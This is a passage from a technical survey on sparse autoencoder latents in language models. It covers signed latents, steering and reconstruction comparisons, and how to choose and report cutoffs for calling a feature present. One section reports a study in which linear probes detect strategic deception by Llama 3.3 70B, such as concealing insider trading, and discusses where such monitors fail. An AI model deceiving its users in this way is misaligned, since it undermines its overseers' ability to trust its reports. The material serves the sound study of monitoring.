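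It also fits the training objective, which rewards good reconstruction with few active latents. Combining two features in one latent adds little to the loss if their directions are nearly opposite, whatever the features mean. The paper's motivating example is a latent for pressure that is too high or too low, but the loss doesn't favour related pairs like this over unrelated ones.

The researchers then tested whether the same latents could control the models in both directions. They evaluated 146 of them, each on 12 held-out passages where the latent was active. To change a latent's activation from a to a*, they added (a* − a)d to the activation vector. They varied a* from strongly negative to strongly positive, within the latent's normal range, and recorded how the log-probability of every next token changed at the two extremes. Their score is minus the correlation between these two sets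 of changes. It is 1 if a negative push produces the reverse pattern of a positive push, and −1 if both produce the same pattern.

Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, with site averages from 0.92 to 0.97 in Pythia-1B and from 0.52 to 0.80 in SmolLM3-3B. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Pushes of the same length along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, so pushing either way disturbed the output similarly. The researchers also drove the two latents in opposition in 30 nearly opposite pairs of gated latents, which scored between −0.38 and −0.71. They conclude that a single signed latent works as a two-way control and that an opposite pair doesn't.

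The conclusion about signed latents is well supported, but it doesn't conflict with the audit. If a small push changes the model's output roughly in proportion, the reverse push reverses the change, whether or not the two sides have opposite meanings. For example, if a latent has cats on one side and tax law on the other, pushing it toward cats may raise the scores of words about cats, and pushing it toward tax law may lower them. However, the negative scores for random directions show that pushes of this size don't always reverse in this way, so the directions of signed latents must have a stronger direct influence on the output than random directions do.

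The result for pairs is harder to interpret. The model receives only the edited activation vector, so the effect of an edit doesn't depend on which SAE produced it. If two decoder directions had a cosine of −1, driving their latents in opposition would move the activation vector back and forth along one line, as a signed latent does. The low scores must therefore come from the particular directions or the size of the edits. The matched latents may have been less opposite than "nearly opposite" implies, or their directions may have had little influence on the output. A useful additional control would push a single gated latent both ways along its decoder direction, forcing its activation below 0 as Bal did in the toy network.

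### Why signed latents can reconstruct worse

Nelson and colleagues, also in May 2026, reported a reconstruction result opposite to that of *AbsTopK*. They wanted SAEs that learn the same dictionary and activations every time they are trained, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Their first change to a TopK SAE was to allow signed activations.

The second change was a penalty on each pair of latents that fire together, equal to the squared cosine between their decoder directions. It pushes those directions toward right angles. They prove that if these directions are close enough to right angles and the data are varied enough, two SAEs with a small reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionary and activations. They call an SAE with both changes an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. A further version replaces the usual encoder with one that refines its activations in five steps.

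They trained all versions with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M, a language model, and DINOv2, a vision model. The results for Pythia-160M were:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries between runs | Overlap of active latents between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

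AbsTopK was more stable between runs than TopK, but its error was about 7% higher, and 8% higher on DINOv2 (0.235 compared with 0.217). AbsTopK also did worse than TopK on all four further tests with Pythia-160M, including spurious correlation removal, where it scored 0.330 compared with TopK's 0.381. In the AbsTopK paper, it had the best score on that test at every layer.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that the removal test may favour TopK, because setting a TopK latent to 0 removes a concept, while 0 is the middle of a signed latent's range. The effect should depend on what the signed latent's positive and negative sides represent. If they represent male and female, setting the latent to 0 removes both, as the test requires, but if they represent unrelated concepts, it also removes one that the classifier may need.

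The higher reconstruction error is more surprising, because AbsTopK allows every set of activations that TopK can produce. With the same dictionary and the best possible activations, AbsTopK would reconstruct at least as well as TopK, so the higher error must come from how the encoder computes the activations or from how training proceeds.

One likely cause is that TopK can ignore negative pre-activations. A latent whose pre-activation is usually −2.6 is inactive under TopK, and the exact value doesn't matter. Under AbsTopK, the same latent takes one of the k places even if using it makes the reconstruction worse. To avoid this, its usual pre-activation has to be close to 0, which would be easy to arrange with a separate encoder bias for each latent. The SAEs in *AbsTopK* have such biases, but those of Nelson and colleagues only subtract a single shared vector, which can't adjust 4,096 latents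 independently. This difference could explain the conflict, although nobody seems to have tested it.

The five-step encoder lowered the iSAE's error from 0.179 to 0.148, a much larger change than the difference between TopK and AbsTopK. This also suggests that the encoder matters more than the choice between the two. But Nelson and colleagues didn't combine the five-step encoder with TopK, so we can't tell whether a better encoder helps signed SAEs more than TopK SAEs.

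Nelson and colleagues attribute the conflict to possible differences in training. Such differences could have helped AbsTopK in the original comparison. Under TopK, a latent is dead if a large mean activation keeps its pre-activation strongly negative, the problem that Simon and colleagues studied. Under AbsTopK, the same latent fires on nearly every input, so training can correct it. Nelson and colleagues start their shared vector at the geometric median and add a loss that prevents dead latents, which removes most of this disadvantage for TopK. The training set-up described in *AbsTopK* includes neither measure.

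The features of real networks may also be mostly non-negative. In synthetic data, where Nelson and colleagues gave the true features positive and negative values, AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318. If most features in Pythia-160M also took both signs, AbsTopK should improve reconstruction at least somewhat there too, particularly with a small dictionary, where every latent saved is useful. The lack of improvement is only weak evidence for non-negative features, since the encoder could be masking the benefit. Training TopK and AbsTopK on the same activations, with and without separate encoder biases, would test this with little compute. If AbsTopK still reconstructed worse with the biases, the evidence for non-negative features would be considerably stronger.

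## Choosing and testing a cutoff for presence

A latent fires when its activation is nonzero, but this does not always match whether the input contains the concept. Interference can make a latent fire when the concept is absent, and competition under TopK can keep it off when the concept is present. An analyst therefore needs to choose a cutoff for calling a feature present and test it on inputs whose content is known. This cutoff may differ from the latent's built-in threshold.

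### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of all inputs to which it applies. A latent defines the set of inputs on which it fires, and a group of latents defines the set of inputs on which all of them fire. The paper gives three standards for how well such a set matches a concept.

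Detection requires the latent or group to fire on every input with the concept, except for a set of cases with probability 0. A latent that fires on everything therefore detects every concept. Separation also requires the latent or group not to fire on inputs in the data without the concept. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a latent falls short of separation by adding the probability of missed cases to that of false alarms. Approximation extends the comparison to the whole activation space, including regions that contain no data, and allows a total error of up to ε. A second probability distribution determines how much each region counts.

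In the running example, inputs without the concept average 3.0 along d, inputs with it average 5.0, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. A cutoff of 2.0 detects almost every input with the concept, missing only about one in a billion, but 97.7% of inputs without it also lie above the cutoff. A cutoff of 4.0 separates the two groups much better. It may still approximate the concept badly, because everything above 4.0 counts as a case of the concept, including a position of 50.0, which no input has ever reached.

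A group of ReLU latents can separate some concepts that a single one can't. For example, if one latent fires on anything warmer than cold and another fires on anything cooler than hot, they fire together only on lukewarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested such groups using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that are flagged. For a synthetic concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405 and a group of seven had 0.887. For images of tench, a kind of fish, a group of five raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. They counted any activation above 0 as firing, so a higher cutoff on one latent might have produced some of this improvement.

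They also looked for latents that represent the first letter of a token in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and took the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens it fired on approximately matched those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "b near the start". A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a good score on one sample doesn't guarantee a good match elsewhere.

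### Prevalence and the best cutoff

In the running example, a cutoff of 4.0 flags 97.7% of inputs with the concept (the recall) and 2.3% of inputs without it (the false-positive rate). Precision, the share of flagged inputs that have the concept, also depends on prevalence. Among 10,000 inputs at 10% prevalence, the cutoff flags 977 of the 1,000 with the concept and about 205 of the 9,000 without it, so precision is 977/1,182, or 83%. At 1% prevalence, it flags 98 inputs with the concept and 225 without it, and precision falls to 30%.

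AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the cutoff or the prevalence. It is 0.998 in both cases, even though most flagged inputs in the second case are false alarms.

The cutoff that minimises the total number of errors is the position at which an input is equally likely to have or lack the concept. Let p be the prevalence, c the cutoff and σ the standard deviation. With normal distributions, the two groups are equally common at c when

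p × exp(−(c − 5)²/2σ²) = (1 − p) × exp(−(c − 3)²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms and solving for c gives

c = 4 + (σ²/2) × ln((1 − p)/p)

At 50% prevalence the logarithm is 0, so the best cutoff is the midpoint, 4. At 10% prevalence the best cutoff is 4 + (0.25/2) × ln 9 = 4.27, where 2 is the gap between the averages. This cutoff gives 93% recall and 95% precision, and it misclassifies 1.2% of all inputs, compared with 2.3% at the midpoint.

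This assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − p)/(rp)). At 10% prevalence and r = 9, the best cutoff is 4.0 again. A safety monitor might reasonably use an even lower cutoff.

A JumpReLU latent's threshold has a different purpose. In the earlier example, with the sparsity penalty λ = 1, the best threshold was 4.28 along d (1.28 above 3.0), almost the same as the error-minimising cutoff. The match is a coincidence, because doubling λ would raise the threshold to about 4.38 without changing which inputs have the concept.

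### The bias of a logistic probe

A probe trained by logistic regression has its own built-in cutoff. It estimates the log-odds of the concept, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In the example, the correct formula is

log-odds = 8(d·x) − 32 + ln(p/(1 − p))

The prevalence of the concept in the training data changes the probe's bias but not its weight on d·x. The bias is −32 if half of the training inputs have the concept, −34.2 if 10% do, and −36.6 if 1% do. The probe's output is therefore zero at d·x = 4.0, 4.27 and 4.57, respectively.

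Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. If they use the probe where 10% of examples contain the concept, they should add ln(1/9), or −2.2, to its bias. Otherwise it will flag too many inputs. Weighting the training examples so that both classes count equally has a similar effect, so it may also require a correction.

The correction works only if each group looks the same in training and in use. If the probe was trained to distinguish happy reviews from neutral ones and the new data also contains sad reviews, the contrast class has changed as well as the prevalence.

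### Weak and strong activations

We have assumed so far that a higher position makes the concept more likely. Bricken and colleagues tested this for SAE latents in a one-layer language model. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

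Even the weakest activations are strong evidence when the concept is this rare. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, so the odds that a token is in Arabic script are about 1 to 768. Among tokens with a barely positive activation, the share is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so such an activation multiplies the odds by about 256. If 10% of tokens were in Arabic script and the latent responded as before to both Arabic and other tokens, a barely positive activation would mean a 97% chance of Arabic script. The probability of Arabic script at each activation level thus depends on the text as well as the latent.

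High specificity doesn't guarantee high recall. The latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. An analyst who used only the first latent would miss these tokens, whatever the cutoff.

Labelling errors can also make weak activations look less specific than they are. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues labelled text automatically by searching for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent and the labels often disagreed at lower activations. In all but two of the disagreements they examined, the text did indicate DNA, but in a form the rule missed, such as groups of letters separated by spaces. A cutoff fitted to those labels would therefore have been too high.

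Abstract concepts are harder to label automatically. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate how well a latent's description matched the text on which it fired, using about 1,000 activations per latent. For a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge, nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

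The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that the ratings classed the text at the latent's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. It also criticised showing examples from evenly spaced activation intervals. If a latent's maximum activation is 10 and nine tenths of its activations are below 1, nine of ten evenly spaced intervals cover only the strongest tenth of activations. Deciles, which each contain the same number of activations, would represent typical activations better.

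This is a good objection to naming a latent after its strongest activations and then calling the concept present whenever the latent fires. It is weaker if the claim covers only strong activations. The cutoff then affects what the latent means as well as how many errors there are, since a high cutoff may select the bridge while a lower one may select a looser group of landmarks.

Weak activations also contribute less to the reconstruction. In the running example at 10% prevalence, inputs with the concept account for only 18% of the firings of a ReLU latent with its zero at 3.0, but 53% of its total activation. Bricken and colleagues use this kind of weighting to argue that the Arabic latent mainly contributes to Arabic text. The argument is fair for the latent's average effect, but it doesn't make an individual weak activation more reliable evidence of the concept.

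### Explanations tested across the whole range

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied the same issue by having one language model describe what a latent responds to and another use the description to predict where the latent fires. For each latent, the researchers tested the predictions on 100 examples where it fired, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 where it didn't.

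Explanations based only on the strongest activations were better at ruling out examples where the latent was off, but their accuracy was lower in other activation deciles, especially the weakest. Explanations based on the whole range lost less accuracy on weak activations, though some were too broad to be useful. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this trade-off.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive examples also makes the explanations look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that a latent is active in less than 0.01% of relevant contexts. Suppose an explanation correctly classifies 90% of the active examples and 90% of the inactive ones. Its precision is 90% on the balanced test, but would be about 0.09% if only 0.01% of the examples were active.

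*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fires in Python code documentation in its top seven deciles of activation, but whose weaker activations occur in many unrelated contexts. *DECODE* (2026) samples examples across activation strengths when it generates explanations for Gemma 2 9B, and notes that activating examples alone can't show whether an explanation is specific. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found that raising its activation threshold left fewer latents but improved their interpretation scores.

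### Cutoffs in use

Researchers choose cutoffs in several ways. The table applies five of them to the running example, assuming that the latent's zero is at 3.0. "Half of maximum" uses the expected highest position among 1,000 inputs with the concept.

| Rule | Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-zero activation | 3.0 | 100% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
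| Midpoint | 4.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 83% | 30% |
| 1% false positives | 4.16 | 95% | 1.0% | 91% | 49% |
| Fewest errors at 10% prevalence | 4.27 | 93% | 0.5% | 95% | 63% |
| Half of maximum | 4.81 | 65% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% |

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models fine-tuned to have particular quirks, counts a latent as firing if its activation is above 0. It also reports the share of total activation that comes from relevant latents, which gives weak firings less weight. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to 0, so a cutoff of 0 is stricter there than for the ReLU latent in the table.

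The study takes each latent's highest activation over all tokens in a prompt. This is sensible for ranking latents, but a cutoff chosen for single tokens can fail on this maximum. With a false-positive rate of 2.3% per token, a text of 100 independent tokens without the concept would have about a 90% chance of at least one false positive. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a cutoff of 4.86, which would detect only 61% of single tokens with the concept. The increase in false positives would be smaller in real text, because activations of nearby tokens are correlated.

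A cutoff can be a share of the highest activation among all latents on the same input, or of the latent's own maximum. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the first kind, selecting latents whose activation exceeds a set fraction of that highest activation. A latent can therefore miss the cutoff because another one is unusually strong, as under TopK. Replying to a comment, the LessWrong post's author suggested the second kind, hiding activations below about half of the latent's own maximum.

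A latent's own maximum is an unstable reference, however, because larger samples usually contain more extreme values. In the example, increasing the number of inputs with the concept from 1,000 to a million would raise the cutoff from 4.81 to 5.22 and reduce recall from 65% to 33%. The cutoff also depends on the choice of zero point. Half of the maximum measured from the all-zero vector is only 3.31 for the smaller sample, and 27% of inputs without the concept exceed it.

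*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a quantile to calculate how often latents are active. It pools the positive activations of all latents in an SAE and counts only those above the median. This removes about half of all firings regardless of whether the feature is present, and a latent whose activations are usually small may never count as active. Using a separate median for each latent would fix the second problem but not the first. In the running example at 10% prevalence, the median positive activation is 3.43, and a cutoff there has a precision of only 36%.

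A cutoff set at a fixed activation value has the same problem with scale. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* compares several kinds of SAE at a threshold of 15. Its own design yields over 4,000 interpretable latents at that threshold, while ReLU and gated SAEs each yield over 1,000. But the paper acknowledges that the same threshold may be unfair to crosscoders, which combine activations from several layers.

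With labeled data, an analyst can choose a cutoff by the errors it produces. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, selects latents that reach a required precision and counts how many cases of a concept activate at least one of them. It repeats this for required precisions from 30% to 98%. Combining latents can lower precision. Suppose two latents fire on the same 80 cases of a concept, and each also fires on 20 inputs without it, with no overlap between the two sets of 20. Each latent has a precision of 80%, but together they flag 120 inputs, 80 of them correctly, so their joint precision is 67%.

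### A fixed false-positive rate

Safety researchers may have few realistic examples of what they want to detect, but they usually have plenty of ordinary text. They can set a probe's cutoff so that it flags, say, 1% of that text. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance without an estimate of how common the dangerous behaviour is.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such a cutoff in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to more realistic situations in which Llama 3.3 70B Instruct behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. At a cutoff that flagged 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Its AUROC on the test datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

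The cutoff therefore kept high recall on new kinds of deception, but the 1% false-positive rate applies only to text like the chat data. Honest responses in a conversation about insider trading may score closer to the cutoff. If a test dataset had an AUROC of 0.96, and the scores of honest and deceptive responses were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff that caught 95% of the deceptive responses would also flag about 20% of the honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered current probes promising for monitoring but not a robust defence against deception.

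A shift in the mean of the activations changes the false-positive rate too. In the running example, an increase of 0.5 along d would raise the rate from 1% to 9% at a cutoff of 4.16. AUROC wouldn't reveal this, but an analyst could detect it by measuring the share of fresh ordinary text inputs that are flagged.

Ordinary text used to choose the cutoff must also be free of the concept. If 1% of it contains the concept, a cutoff set to flag 1% of the text rises from 4.16 to 4.48 and recall falls from 95% to 85%, because many of the inputs the analyst treats as false alarms are real cases.

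### Whether presence has only two values

All these cutoffs assume that a concept is either present or absent. A histogram of activations with two humps seems to support this assumption, and the natural cutoff is in the gap between them, but the number of humps also depends on the concept's prevalence. In the running example, the histogram has two humps at 10% prevalence, but below about 1.3% the second hump disappears into the tail of the first, even though every input still either has the concept or lacks it.

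Chen and colleagues varied the share of related facts in a set of 2,591 facts from 0% to 100% and compared the resulting activation distributions. The distributions of SAE latents changed distinctly with the share, while those of the network's neurons overlapped. This suggests that the latents were more selective. But replacing unrelated facts with related ones would also shift the distribution of a latent that measures degrees of relatedness, so the result doesn't show that presence has only two values.

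Paulo and colleagues argue that treating latents as on or off loses little, because they are so rarely active. In their view, one could predict most of a latent's variance by guessing 0 when it is off and its average positive activation when it is on. For a rare latent whose positive activations have mean m and standard deviation s, the share of variance this explains is about

m²/(m² + s²)

With m = 2.0 and s = 0.5, it is 94%. But if m and s are equal, as in an exponential distribution, it is only 50%, however rare the latent is. It depends on how much the positive activations vary, and low density alone doesn't limit that variation.

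Quirke and colleagues tested on/off codes by training models whose latents can only be 0 or 1. These models apply TopK and then replace every positive activation with 1, so a latent adds the same vector whenever it fires. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, with an extra linear connection from input to output.

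If weak activations were mostly noise, making a transcoder's latents binary (on or off) should remove that noise with little harm to the model's predictions. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary latents did have better average interpretability scores. But replacing the MLP's output with the binary transcoder's harmed predictions more than replacing it with a continuous transcoder's. The binary transcoder also had more latents that fired very often, some of them on over half of all tokens with no clear meaning. In the continuous transcoder used for comparison, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. When scores were weighted by how often each latent fired, continuous transcoders did slightly better.

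In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary transcoder scored higher even with this weighting, at 0.801 compared with 0.658 on a test of whether explanations identify the right tokens. On/off codes may therefore not always produce frequent, uninterpretable latents, though one run is little evidence.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that some mixing of meanings is unavoidable and that removing it from weak activations only moves it to frequent latents. A simpler possibility is that some features vary in degree. Suppose a quantity has eight equally common levels, from 0 to 7. Three on/off latents with decoder vectors of lengths 4, 2 and 1 along the same line can represent every level exactly, but each fires on half the inputs. The one with the shortest vector fires on levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, a set that no natural description would fit. A single continuous latent could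 represent the same quantity.

This explanation would fit their suggestion of combining binary and continuous latents in one model, and it fits the distinction Prieto and colleagues draw between features that record presence and those that record a value. One could test it by checking whether the frequent binary latents tend to share a line, as the three in this example do.

Good scores don't guarantee that a binary latent matches its description. One such latent had perfect scores for an explanation based on the verb "search", but Quirke and colleagues found uses of the word on which it didn't fire. The test missed them because its negative examples were random passages, which seldom mention searching. Passages that contain the word but don't activate the latent would have been a harder test.

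### Reporting that a feature is present

Suppose an analyst uses the direction and averages in the running example to report that a product review is happy. The analyst should state that position is measured along d from 3.0, the average for neutral reviews, that larger values mean happier reviews, and that a review counts as happy above 1.27 on this scale, or 4.27 measured from the all-zero vector. An analyst who hasn't tested sad reviews should not assign a meaning to negative values.

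A report on a cutoff should also give the prevalence in the test data, here 10%, along with the recall, here 93%, and the false positive rate, here 0.5%. A reader who knows only that precision was 95% can't tell how the cutoff would perform on a site where 1% of reviews are happy. With the recall and false positive rate, the reader can calculate that precision there would be about 65%, provided that happy reviews and other reviews each have the same distribution as in the test data.

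The analyst should measure these rates on reviews that were not used to choose the direction or cutoff, and state whether they apply to single tokens or whole reviews. If happiness varies smoothly, the position along the direction will be more informative than a label of "present" or "absent".
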